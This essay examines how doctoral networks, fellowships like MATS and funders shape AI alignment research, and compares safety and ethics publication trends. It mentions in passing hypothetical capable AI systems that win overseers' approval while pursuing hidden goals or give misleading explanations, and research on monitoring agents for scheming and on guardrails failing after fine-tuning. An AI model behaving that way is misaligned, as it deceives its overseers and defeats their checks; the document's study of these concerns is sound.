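Two job adverts from late 2024 appear to describe one of the pairs, although neither refers to the other as its counterpart. Both concern an AI assistant for mental-health workers, patients and their carers. It would summarise documents, help with notes and support treatment planning.

The technical candidate works at the Technical University of Denmark and studies how to align a model for use in mental health. ResearchersJob's *PhD Position in Horizon-MSCA Doctoral Network 'AlignAI', DTU, Denmark* calls for a degree in a field such as computer science or statistics, strong programming skills and experience with language models.

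The social-science candidate works in the Copenhagen region's child and adolescent mental-health services. Region Hovedstaden's *PhD position in the HORIZON-MSCA Doctoral Network "alignAI"* calls for a degree in a subject such as psychology, anthropology or public health. The candidate interviews the people the assistant would affect and evaluates whether they find it acceptable.

The planned secondments bring each candidate closer to the other's field. The computer scientist goes to the same clinic and to Datacation, while the social scientist works with Lütge in Munich and with Fujitsu.

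A third candidate, Simay Toplu, is a psychologist in Munich who looks for ethical risks in existing mental-health tools and helps develop standards for them. Toplu compares the work to "quality-checking a digital therapist", IEAI reports.

By May 2025 the mental-health group had narrowed its plan to a chatbot that helps parents navigate the care system when their child may have a mental-health condition. The chatbot would look up relevant documents before answering. The social scientist might learn from interviews that parents want to know immediately how long the waiting list is, even if the answer is upsetting. The computer scientist could then test whether the chatbot gives the waiting time or only reassures them.

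Twinning steers the work of both researchers. A computer scientist who needs a colleague's interviews can't easily switch to a topic that concerns only the model, and a social scientist whose colleague is building a chatbot is less free to conclude that parents would be better served by a staffed telephone line.

### A first lesson in trade-offs

The candidates met in Munich in May 2025 for a kick-off event and a four-day training school. According to IEAI, a panel on whose values language models should follow concluded that values are plural and depend on context. Other sessions covered data ethics, research with vulnerable groups and how to involve children and marginalised communities in designing AI.

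In one exercise, candidates played the police, social services, software developers and groups representing survivors. They had to agree on how an AI system would screen calls to a child-abuse hotline, including which personal data it could use and how readily it should flag a family.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 calls concern a child in danger. A cautious system flags 50 calls and finds 30 of those children, so it wrongly flags 20 families and misses 20 children. A more aggressive system flags 200 calls and finds 45 of the children, but wrongly flags 155 families. More data might improve both systems, but no measurement can determine how many families it is acceptable to investigate wrongly in order to find one more child. The sociotechnical framing treats choosing who decides this as part of alignment.

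None of the sessions IEAI describes was about models that deceive their overseers. The judges who took Henry Manne's economics course learned to look for costs and incentives in cases they would have heard anyway. The Munich school may similarly have taught candidates to look first for the people a system affects. The school's influence would be hard to separate from selection, since the candidates had applied for posts with that emphasis.

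### What the network has published

Idiap's *Publications of project AlignAI* shows only part of the network's output because it covers one institution. Most of the doctorates are also only about halfway through.

The network's journalism research is the furthest developed. In *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) interviewed ten people at a local newsroom in continental Europe. The interviewees judged AI less by its performance than by whether editors stayed in charge, whether it was clear who was responsible for mistakes, and whether taking part in decisions about AI counted as work or was an extra burden. The study proposes a grid for planning participation, with one axis for how much influence someone has and the other for whether it extends to their own work, the whole organisation or public rules. For example, a reporter who can reject an AI-written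 headline has more influence than one who merely attends a briefing on company policy, but over a smaller area.

Ten interviews in one newsroom are enough to propose such a scheme but not to show that it works, and Sorrentino and colleagues present it as a framework for others to test. They also say that journalists can often affect how a tool looks and when they use it but rarely have any say over the model's training data or objectives, a limit that applies to alignAI itself.

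In *FAccT-Checked*, the same researchers (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) review 209 sources on AI and editorial authority and describe two shifts in power. Journalists begin to defer to a model's judgement while remaining responsible for what they publish. Decisions also move out of the newsroom to the companies that supply the models and distribute the news.

The review draws little on technical safety research. It cites in passing Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles) and a study of value systems that emerge in AI models. Its selection criteria excluded purely technical studies that did not consider values, governance or the effects on newsrooms.

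Other papers on Idiap's list are more technical. One investigates why a model's safety guardrails collapse after further training by comparing the data used for the original alignment with the data used later. This research is useful under both framings, because a clinic that adapts a chatbot to its own documents needs to know whether it will still refuse dangerous requests, and so does anyone worried about the misuse of a much more capable model. Another paper improves a model's reasoning by generating several answers and choosing the best, which would be useful to people with no interest in alignment.

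People in the network also know about the concerns of technical safety researchers. Kara, a student assistant on the project, wrote an introduction to alignment that describes it as political, sociological and philosophical as well as technical. The further reading includes Stuart Russell's book on the problem of controlling AI and an interview with Jan Leike about making superintelligence safe. So far, though, these concerns have had little influence on the network's journalism papers.

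The candidates' accounts suggest that alignAI changed some of their work. Toplu had studied social media and well-being, and saw the network as a chance to move to language models. Julia Li, who works on the meaning of values in alignment, told IEAI that the network enabled collaborations that would otherwise have been hard to start. But Toplu called the move a natural next step, and IEAI published both accounts to celebrate the funding programme.

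### The argument for asking whose values

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson briefly made the case for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety. Governments and companies were starting to spend heavily on the field, and Lazar and Nelson argued that its prevailing technical agenda could not resolve the most important questions. Because an AI system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on its design, they argued, no single group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks matter and which values a safe system should follow. They thought a sociotechnical approach was necessary to limit the dangers of more advanced AI as well as present-day harms.

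A later version of the argument looks at what alignment researchers do in practice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, written by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind, universities and the OECD, bases its complaint about undefined values on 94 papers, most of which rely on preferences instead. Many developers train a model by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A common method then gives each answer a score that fits the choices:

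chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If 60% of raters prefer a comforting answer from the mental-health chatbot and 40% prefer a frank one, the comforting answer will score about 0.4 higher. A model trained only to earn the highest score would then give the comforting answer every time. The scores would also be the same whether all the raters were slightly unsure or patients and clinicians firmly disagreed. In the second case, the developer has settled a dispute by majority vote, perhaps unknowingly.

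The paper also warns that researchers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, which could leave people with fewer ways to challenge the values in a system.

The sample probably exaggerates how much the whole field relies on preferences. The researchers started from four influential papers about training models on human preferences or feedback and looked at papers that cite them, which are likely to use preferences too. This bias matters less for the finding that most of the papers leave values undefined, because researchers who rely on preferences could still explain what they think preferences measure.

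*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* compares alignment to a contract between a developer and a model. No contract can cover every situation, and people fill the gaps with customs, professional standards and courts. For example, a nurse has some idea of how to behave towards a patient's frightened brother even if the job description doesn't mention him. On this view, researchers who want a model to handle unforeseen situations should study how societies handle them.

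### Systems more capable than their overseers

A technical safety researcher could accept all of this and still think it leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Under this definition, whose wishes the system should follow is a separate question, and answering it well doesn't make the system try to follow them.

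Much of alignAI's research uses interviews, workshops and user tests. These methods depend on people noticing when something is wrong, so they become less reliable as a system's abilities exceed those of the people checking it. For example, even if parents and clinicians agree on what good advice is, a future chatbot might predict what they will approve of better than they can judge the advice. It could then win every panel's approval while pursuing some other goal.

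Explainability is the part of alignAI's programme that best addresses the risk of bad goals, since an overseer who understood a model's reasons might catch one. But a capable model could give a convincing explanation that isn't the real one. *Doctoral Candidate (Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions Project) / LLM robustness* advertises an alignAI post on a version of this problem, studying how well explanations hold up against prompts designed to break them. This research is still far from detecting deception by a system more capable than its examiners.

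Another answer is that control always belongs to someone. If researchers found a way to make a very capable system reliably obey its operator, the operator's power would grow with the system's abilities, so it would matter more who the operator was and who could overrule them. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a small present-day example, in which editorial power shifts to AI suppliers. This is a strong reason to study both questions, but it doesn't make interviews a good way to find hidden goals.

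Some critics doubt that the technical project can succeed. *Toward a Theory of Value* cites an argument by Marcus Arvan that people will always disagree about morality, and that any finite set of observations fits countless patterns of behaviour, most of them misaligned. A model that has behaved well in every test might therefore behave badly in the next situation. This argument supports the technical side at least as much as its critics, because it gives reason to worry about capable systems however carefully people have chosen the values. If it is right, better training data and better workshops would not be enough, and the sensible response may be not to build some systems.

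Technical and sociotechnical researchers may need each other most on the use of AI to judge other AI. Technical researchers want it because people may be unable to check a more capable system without help. Sociotechnical critics object that it removes people from decisions about values. An oversight method would be hard to trust unless it addressed both concerns, but alignAI's early papers don't attempt to design one that does.

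### A British centre with a named field

Britain also pays universities to train groups of PhD students on a shared theme, through centres for doctoral training. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, held a competition for centres in AI, and King's College London and Imperial College London won funding for a centre in safe and trusted AI. The centre opened in 2019.

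The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and logical statements. If a treatment-planning system has a rule against combining two particular drugs, a researcher can try to prove that no sequence of steps will break the rule. A language model does not contain such a rule in a form that people can read directly. The centre considers a system safe if its designers can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trusted if users have good reason to be confident in it. The centre's approach is closer to the technical safety framing than alignAI's is, although its main concern is not superhuman AI.

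The British funder chose AI as the field, while the universities chose the focus on safety and the preference for symbolic methods. The funder's choice guaranteed that the money would train people in AI and gave universities a reason to write proposals on the subject, but it did not determine which idea of safety the students would learn. The EU did not encourage AI proposals in this way. If alignAI had not been funded, its money could have gone to a network on batteries or medieval trade, whereas the British money would probably have gone to another AI centre.

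## MATS and other mentor-led fellowships

A doctoral candidate in alignAI has three years to work on a topic, while most alignment fellowships last a few months. The largest, MATS, is a nonprofit programme based mainly in Berkeley and London. Each fellow joins a stream, a research agenda led by one or more mentors. MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its biggest cohort so far, according to its *Summer 2026*.

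The next MATS cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows in technical streams can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, twice the limit for other streams. Afterwards, fellows can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension at $7,680 a month, which brings total pay to about $111,000 over 15 months for those who take the longest extension. More than 80% of applicants get an extension. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes the requirement for an extension only as "strong research potential", and some fellows presumably don't apply because they or their mentors doubt they would meet it.

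### Getting in

Applicants choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as theory or policy, and take a short reasoning test. Those who want to do experiments then take one or two further tests of research judgement and technical skill. People who pass these stages apply to specific streams, where mentors may interview them or set more tasks. MATS makes offers by matching mentors' rankings of applicants with applicants' rankings of streams. MATS says about 4% to 7% of applicants get a place.

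*MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis from May 2026, counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026. That would mean about 5% got a place, in line with MATS's own figure. The analysis appears to use MATS's application records, but it is hosted outside MATS's website and its origin is unconfirmed.

For that cohort, according to the unsigned analysis, language models graded applications to the experimental track with this formula:

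score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1 for experience directly related to the chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. An applicant with 9 out of 10 for every skill would score 9 with directly related experience and 7.2 with distant experience. This is a reasonable way to find people who can produce something in 12 weeks. But the formula may also penalise less experienced people, who are the ones a fellowship could influence most, going by the entrepreneurship experiment.

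Applicants also ranked the risks from AI. Of the fifth whose rankings agreed least with a reference order, 3.8% reached a mentor's final list of preferred candidates, compared with 15.1% of the fifth whose rankings agreed most. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications.

This doesn't prove that anyone lost a place because of their opinions, since people who know the field's usual view of the risks may also be better prepared for its research. But having taken part in more AI safety courses and programmes hardly helped. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher agreement score about 65% of the time. The figure for the number of courses and programmes was 53%, and chance would give 50%. MATS also openly selects for motivation. It tells applicants to the experimental track that "mission alignment is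 highly important" and expects them to explain how their research would reduce the risks from the most advanced AI.

### How mentors get their places

MATS has far more mentor applicants than it can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for about 80. In its account of that round, MATS describes a "chain of trust": it picks advisers, who help pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their own projects.

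MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. They came from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and grantmakers. Each adviser rated applicants out of ten, mostly in areas they knew, and the typical applicant had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7. It also took some applicants with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it worried that its advisers might be biased.

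| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (theories of how ideal agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

If MATS had accepted the same proportion of mentor applicants in every area, it would have had about 11 interpretability mentors instead of 7, and 8 in oversight and control instead of 11. Its selection of mentors therefore changed the mix of topics before any fellow had applied to a stream. Some interpretability mentors took several fellows each, which partly offset the smaller number of mentors in that area.

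Interpretability did worst even though half the advisers worked on it, which is evidence against the idea that experts favour their own subject. The advisers may judge familiar proposals more harshly, or MATS may have thought several proposed interpretability streams were too alike. MATS says that a mentor's value depends on who else it has chosen, and that it wants a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

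The variety is limited because MATS sought a range of perspectives only within existential safety, the field concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Either of the two advisers on value alignment might give a fair hearing to a researcher who studies how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, but that researcher would first have to think of MATS as a suitable place to apply.

When MATS published its account, one reader objected that outsiders could not judge the advisers from totals by field alone. MATS had promised the advisers anonymity so that they would be frank, but later named 10 of the 12 with their permission. One of those named was Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who also advises the UK's Alignment Project.

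### The streams for 2027

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 streams for winter 2027. The table adds up to more than 56 because some streams belong to several tracks.

| Track | Streams |
|---|---|
| Empirical (machine learning experiments) | 34 |
| Policy and governance | 11 |
| Biosecurity | 9 |
| Founding and field-building | 6 |
| Theory | 6 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 |
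| Systems security | 4 |

In winter 2024–25, 26 of the 38 MATS mentors (68%) worked on oversight and control, evaluations or interpretability, all of which now come under the empirical track. That track has 61% of the streams for 2027, or 48% excluding the seven that also belong to biosecurity. The comparison is rough because the 2024–25 figure is a share of mentors, not streams. Still, MATS seems to have broadened, mainly by adding biosecurity, computer security and help for people who want to start organisations.

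None of the seven tracks is about whose values AI should serve, though a few individual streams come closer. In autumn 2026, for example, one mentor offered projects on institutions that could help large numbers of people and AI systems bargain with each other, according to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*.

Employers are harder to count because MATS lists 31 of the streams under mentors' names alone. It lists the other 25 under the name of an organisation or team. Of these, one belongs to Anthropic, two to the UK's AI Security Institute, one to an investment firm and one to Lila Sciences, a company that uses AI for scientific research. Most of the remaining 20 belong to nonprofits and small specialist groups. MATS also advertises mentors from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who are presumably among those listed by name.

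Counting streams probably understates the companies' role, because many Anthropic researchers share a single stream. LawZero and Maksym Andriushchenko, who both won awards from the UK Alignment Project, also have streams at MATS, as does Shafi Goldwasser, one of the fund's advisers.

### Who picks the project

Mentors have usually narrowed the choice of topic a great deal before fellows arrive. In a 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assigned the project and let fellows decide how to carry it out. Everyone in one of Apollo Research's streams worked on the same project, monitoring AI agents for signs of scheming, and the mentor advised them to spend all their working time on it. Other mentors offered a short list of projects. A biosecurity mentor let fellows propose almost anything within the stream's themes, though the mentor had to agree.

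Mentors control the topic but may not change fellows' interests, because fellows apply to streams they already like, much as doctoral students choose advisers for their subjects. However, many fellows don't get their first choice. The unsigned analysis found that, of 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first and 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower.

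MATS could use applicants' rankings of research subjects to measure mentors' influence. Suppose two fellows both rank interpretability first and AI control second, but one is placed in interpretability and the other in control. If the second fellow is still working on control three years later, the placement may have changed that person's career. One pair would be weak evidence, but a pattern across several cohorts would be good evidence. It would still be imperfect, because mentors choose which applicants to rank and may see that one is better suited to the subject.

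### A funder as mentor

MATS depends heavily on one donor. The entries in MATS's *Financial Transparency* add up to $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave $20 million, or 96%. In 2024, Coefficient gave about two thirds of the $6.2 million total. The increase in dependence may be smaller than it looks, because about $1.5 million of the 2024 money came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which handled MATS's finances before MATS became independent. Some of this may have been money that other donors had already given for MATS.

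Coefficient has also offered its own stream, in which fellows work as junior grantmakers on its technical safety team. They help investigate grants and process proposals. They may also interview experts about neglected subjects and try to persuade researchers to work on them, according to MATS. A fellow might draft part of a future call for proposals under a mentor's guidance.

Suppose a fellow drafts a section on monitoring AI agents for a funding call, reads the literature, asks 15 researchers what is missing and recommends four questions. Hundreds of people might see those questions in the call, and some would adjust their plans to match. A trainee who had spent three months on the subject would have influenced far more research than most fellows could do themselves.

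With so few grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team, even two fellows could noticeably increase its capacity, and a newcomer might notice subjects the permanent staff had overlooked. Fellows have about as much freedom as a new grantmaker on the team, but their mentors work closely with them and assign projects jointly.

The weakness is that the newcomers may already belong to the field, because Coefficient looks for people who have written relevant papers, worked at a technical safety organisation or taken part in a mentorship programme. Someone could therefore train on a programme that Coefficient funds, learn grantmaking from its staff and help to write its next list of topics. Prospective founders at MATS could then use that list to choose their projects, since the founding track already suggests Coefficient's 2025 call as a source of ideas. No one in this sequence would need to consider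 whether alignment should include a question missing from the original list.

Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it isn't publicly known whether a fellow's draft has ever appeared in a call. The technical grantmaking stream is not on the list for winter 2027, but the list does include a biosecurity stream led by two other Coefficient staff members, Aman Patel and Adin Richards, according to their biographies on MATS's website. MATS has a policy on conflicts of interest, and it ignored advisers' ratings of themselves when it chose mentors. It would still be awkward for MATS to reject a stream proposed by the foundation that provides nearly all its money.

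### Anthropic and Black in AI Safety and Ethics

Anthropic has run its own fellowship, and its MATS stream works in much the same way. At the start, Anthropic's researchers pitch projects to the fellows, who may also pitch ideas. Fellows have about a week to try some of the projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week they work on an assigned project, and the person who pitched it becomes their main mentor and has the most say over important decisions.

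The stream includes AI control, the internal workings of models, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. It also includes the welfare of AI systems, which extends its scope beyond preventing disasters. Fellows often receive money and mentoring afterwards to finish their papers, and many go on to jobs at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. A fellow who hopes for one of those jobs has a good reason to choose a project that excites researchers there, even if nobody pressures them to.

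A fellowship from Black in AI Safety and Ethics supported *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which argues that AI cannot be safe while anti-Black racism goes unaddressed. Silva did most of the work during the fellowship and wrote the paper with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats a well-off white man as the model of a human being and everyone else as a deviation from it. Silva and Oduro apply this to AI safety, where they think the field's boundaries determine whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias.

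Silva and Oduro tested the argument on conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Before looking at the results, they wrote down three expectations and what would count against each. For example, they expected safety researchers to rely mainly on measurements of models. They would have counted it as evidence against this if safety papers had used evidence from participants or real deployments about as often as ethics papers did. They used language models to classify tens of thousands of abstracts and concluded that all three expectations held.

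A fellow with programming skills could do this kind of study within a few months, so the fellowship's short length doesn't rule out criticism of the field. The study's subject would be a bigger obstacle at MATS, whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Silva might reply that racism already has catastrophic effects. Whether the study fits the programme would then depend on what "catastrophic" means, and the people who choose the fellows decide that.

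One paper can't show what most fellows at Black in AI Safety and Ethics study, or whether the fellowship changed Silva's plans. Silva may already have had the idea and looked for a programme that would welcome it. Even then, the study might not have happened without the fellowship.

### What alumni would have done otherwise

MATS had 631 alumni by the second half of 2026, and reports that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Earlier that year, it reported 80% for those who graduated before 2025. The later figure may be lower because a smaller share of 2025 graduates had found jobs in the field, or because some older alumni had left it.

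Neither figure shows what alumni study. A researcher who moved from fairness to interpretability counts the same as one who always worked on interpretability. The boundary of the field is also unclear. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni classed their work as advancing AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and one of those two described the job as both alignment and pretraining.

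Alumni's own explanations suggest that MATS helps people partly by making them easier to hire. In a 2025 survey described in the unsigned analysis, 32 of the 123 alumni who responded credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with providing a mentor's reference. Satisfied and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, and people can't easily tell what would have happened to them without the programme.

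A better CV can help one person's career without changing the field much. Suppose a safety group has one vacancy and two equally good candidates who would both study AI control. If the MATS graduate gets the job because of a mentor's reference, the graduate benefits but the group does the same research. This may be common, because MATS concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that employers were extremely selective and that promising people could not get in. MATS would add to the field, however, if its training made someone good enough to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

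Data on rejected applicants' later careers would help to separate these possibilities, but MATS does not appear to have published any. The unsigned analysis compares five cohorts of applicants in detail, but its figures on later publications cover only people who got in. The 63 or so people on the waiting list for summer 2026, when roughly 120 received offers, would be a suitable comparison group because mentors had also wanted to work with them.

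One cohort would be too small for a precise answer. If 75% of the 120 and 60% of the 63 later worked in the field, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. Combining four or five cohorts would give a much clearer result. Researchers would also have to account for repeat applicants, of whom there were 569 in summer 2026, and could do so by grouping people by the result of their first application. To measure steering, they would need to record each person's topic as well as their job.

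### Tractable problems and central ones

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had been a MATS mentor, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field had drifted towards problems that are easy to make progress on and away from those that matter most for human survival. To show how this can happen without anyone intending it, Wentworth imagines one newcomer who spends months on a central problem, learns how hard it is and gives up. Another chooses an easier problem, soon gets results and carries on. After several years, the field is full of people like the second.

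A 12-week fellowship could strengthen this effect. MATS wants projects in its empirical track to produce something concrete by the end of the programme, such as a paper or a set of tests. Unlike the Hughes Institute's investigators, most fellows soon need a job, and a fellow who correctly finds that a promising approach to superintelligence can't work may have less to show an employer than one who slightly improves a benchmark. Mentors who know this may pick projects that are more likely to produce results, for their fellows' sake.

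The usual reply is that new researchers learn best from problems where they can quickly find out that they are wrong. They can test a prediction that a monitor will catch a deceptive model in a few days and try again, whereas they might not discover a mistake in a theory about superintelligence for years. On this view, fellows should first learn to do research on manageable problems and can take on harder ones later. Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, starts from the obstacles to safe advanced AI and then chooses the parts that researchers can study on today's models.

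The reply is convincing about how people learn, but it depends on them moving on to other subjects afterwards. Fellows gain contacts, references and job offers in the subject they trained in, which would make it harder to switch. MATS lists the theory group Resolution among the organisations its alumni have founded, so at least some do move towards fundamental questions. Tracking what whole cohorts work on for five or ten years would show whether this is common.

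Wentworth's complaint also applies less to some streams than to others. The Alignment Research Center looks for fellows with strong mathematics to work on a systematic theory of how neural networks behave, and another 2026 stream studied when people could justifiably trust an AI system. Someone who shares Wentworth's view of the central problems might still think the programme has too few such streams, since only 6 of the 56 for 2027 are in theory.

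MATS has since created a longer programme, the Residency, which supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. MATS explains that fundamental problems, such as overseeing systems whose work is too much for people to review, often need years of concentrated effort. The Residency is for research on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so it would probably not support a year-long study of people who use a mental-health chatbot, even though that study would also benefit from the extra time.

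## How the published field has changed and whether funding explains it

If grants and fellowships steer alignment research, their influence should eventually show up in what researchers publish. Two studies have compared the number of AI safety and AI ethics papers at leading AI conferences, where many computer scientists publish their main results. These categories only roughly match the technical safety and sociotechnical framings, since ethics includes subjects such as privacy, but the counts give an idea of how each framing has grown.

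### Safety papers overtake ethics papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. They used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

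| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics | 318 (5%) | 1,213 (6%) |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold. The conferences almost tripled in size, so safety's share of papers grew about 13-fold. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine learning and language conferences, however, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025.

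When Silva and Oduro checked a sample with a second language model, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in either safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central to the paper. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size couldn't produce such a steep rise.

The definition of safety matters more. Silva and Oduro counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research. Under their rules, a paper on tricking a chatbot is about safety, but one on tricking a simple image-recognition system is about reliability. A researcher who worked on tricking image-recognition systems in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved into safety without changing methods much. Attacks on models and defences against them make up a quarter of the safety papers, so such moves could account for a noticeable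 part of the growth.

Broader definitions lead to different results. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers, found mostly by searching for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and the largest group was about coping with errors and oddities in data. Its finding that safety research covers many ordinary engineering problems is therefore partly a result of including "robust" in the search. It also found growth from 2016 onwards, well before ChatGPT. *What Is AI Safety?* considers a definition that includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, most of the ethics papers would be safety papers too, so it would make little sense to say that one had overtaken the other.

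### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They labelled authors by the mix of terms in their papers and measured homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people on the same side:

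homophily = links within a side ÷ all links

Suppose there are 59 pairs of co-authors. In 28 pairs both people work on safety, in 21 both work on ethics, and in the other 10 there is one person from each field. Homophily, the share of pairs in the same field, is 49 ÷ 59, or 83%, which matches the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found. This is high, but it should be compared with 50% rather than zero, because about half of the pairs would still be in the same field if people chose co-authors without regard to field.

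The labels probably exaggerate the divide, because 51% of authors in the network had used both safety and ethics terms. The study's figures for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation counted these mixed authors as either safety or ethics, or left them out. The 83% figure therefore doesn't show how many people already work on both.

Co-writing a paper also pushes two researchers' labels in the same direction, because the paper's terms count towards both labels. If an ethics researcher and a safety researcher write three papers together about deceptive models, both may be labelled safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't remove the problem. A better test would label each person using only papers written without the other.

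Another of their measures suggests a smaller gap. They calculated the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

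Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist in the same network even if the two fields were thoroughly mixed.

Researchers in the two fields also seldom discuss each other's ideas. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score how far papers in each field engaged with the other, and classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, while 59 tried to bridge the fields. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. Someone who has found a faster way to inspect a model's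 inner workings may have no reason to mention fairness.

### Does safety research ignore harm to people?

According to Silva and Oduro, 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from how they sorted the papers. They define ethics as research on the harms AI systems cause to people and groups, so they had already classified most papers about such harms as ethics when they compared the two.

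Their rules for counting harm widen the gap. Neither catastrophic risk nor a general reference to harmful content is enough on its own. An abstract about the risk that a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic might not count, even though its authors clearly have victims in mind.

The two paper counts share 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, which allows a rough test of how much the sorting matters. In their first pass, Silva and Oduro put about 514 of these in safety, 181 in ethics and the rest in the other two classes. If the 181 mention harm as often as other ethics papers do, moving them to safety would raise the share of safety papers in this group that mention harm from 11% to about 29%. The sorting therefore makes a large difference, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

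Other results depend less on the definitions. The field grew enormously, but the share of its attention given to direct harm barely changed. Under the same rules, 10.6% of safety papers mentioned harm in 2020–22 and 11.3% did in 2023–25. About 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with about 10% of ethics papers.

The wording of papers also suggests a real divide. Several papers found that methods meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English. These papers described this as an ethical problem, though they could equally have called it a safety failure. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in safety terms.

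Subject matter explains some of the remaining gap. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 46% of papers on auditing AI systems. Interpretability is the largest safety topic, and research on a model's inner workings offers few reasons to discuss victims. Safety researchers seem to write less about harm to particular groups, but the contrast between 11% and 78% overstates the difference.

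### What studies of researchers add about money

Conference papers show only part of how ideas spread among safety researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, also examines careers advice, online forums, forecasting and prize competitions. In a prize competition, a funder sets a question and pays for the answers its judges like best, so it gives researchers both money and ideas about what matters. The study helps explain how funders could influence the field, but because it describes the field's culture, it can't show what researchers would have studied without the money.

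Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. If so, counts of conference papers may miss much of the work that safety foundations pay for.

Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, which introduces an interview with Ahmed and other contributors to a journal issue on AI, quotes a stronger argument that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. The paper counts only partly support this. Machine learning and language conferences accepted 836 ethics papers in 2025, so they don't exclude the subject. But almost half of the ethics papers at two of the largest machine learning conferences are about privacy, and such conferences rarely publish work on governance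 or public participation. Industrialists' influence could explain this, but so could reviewers' preference for computational methods.

*AI Safety for Everyone*, which criticises defining safety too narrowly, suggests that a broader definition could attract more funding, but doesn't test this. Its main funder, Schmidt Sciences, also pays for technical safety research. In their later study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe funding as one of the scarce resources the two fields struggle over. They add that separate funding sources may make it harder to bring the two communities together, but leave that question to sociologists and anthropologists.

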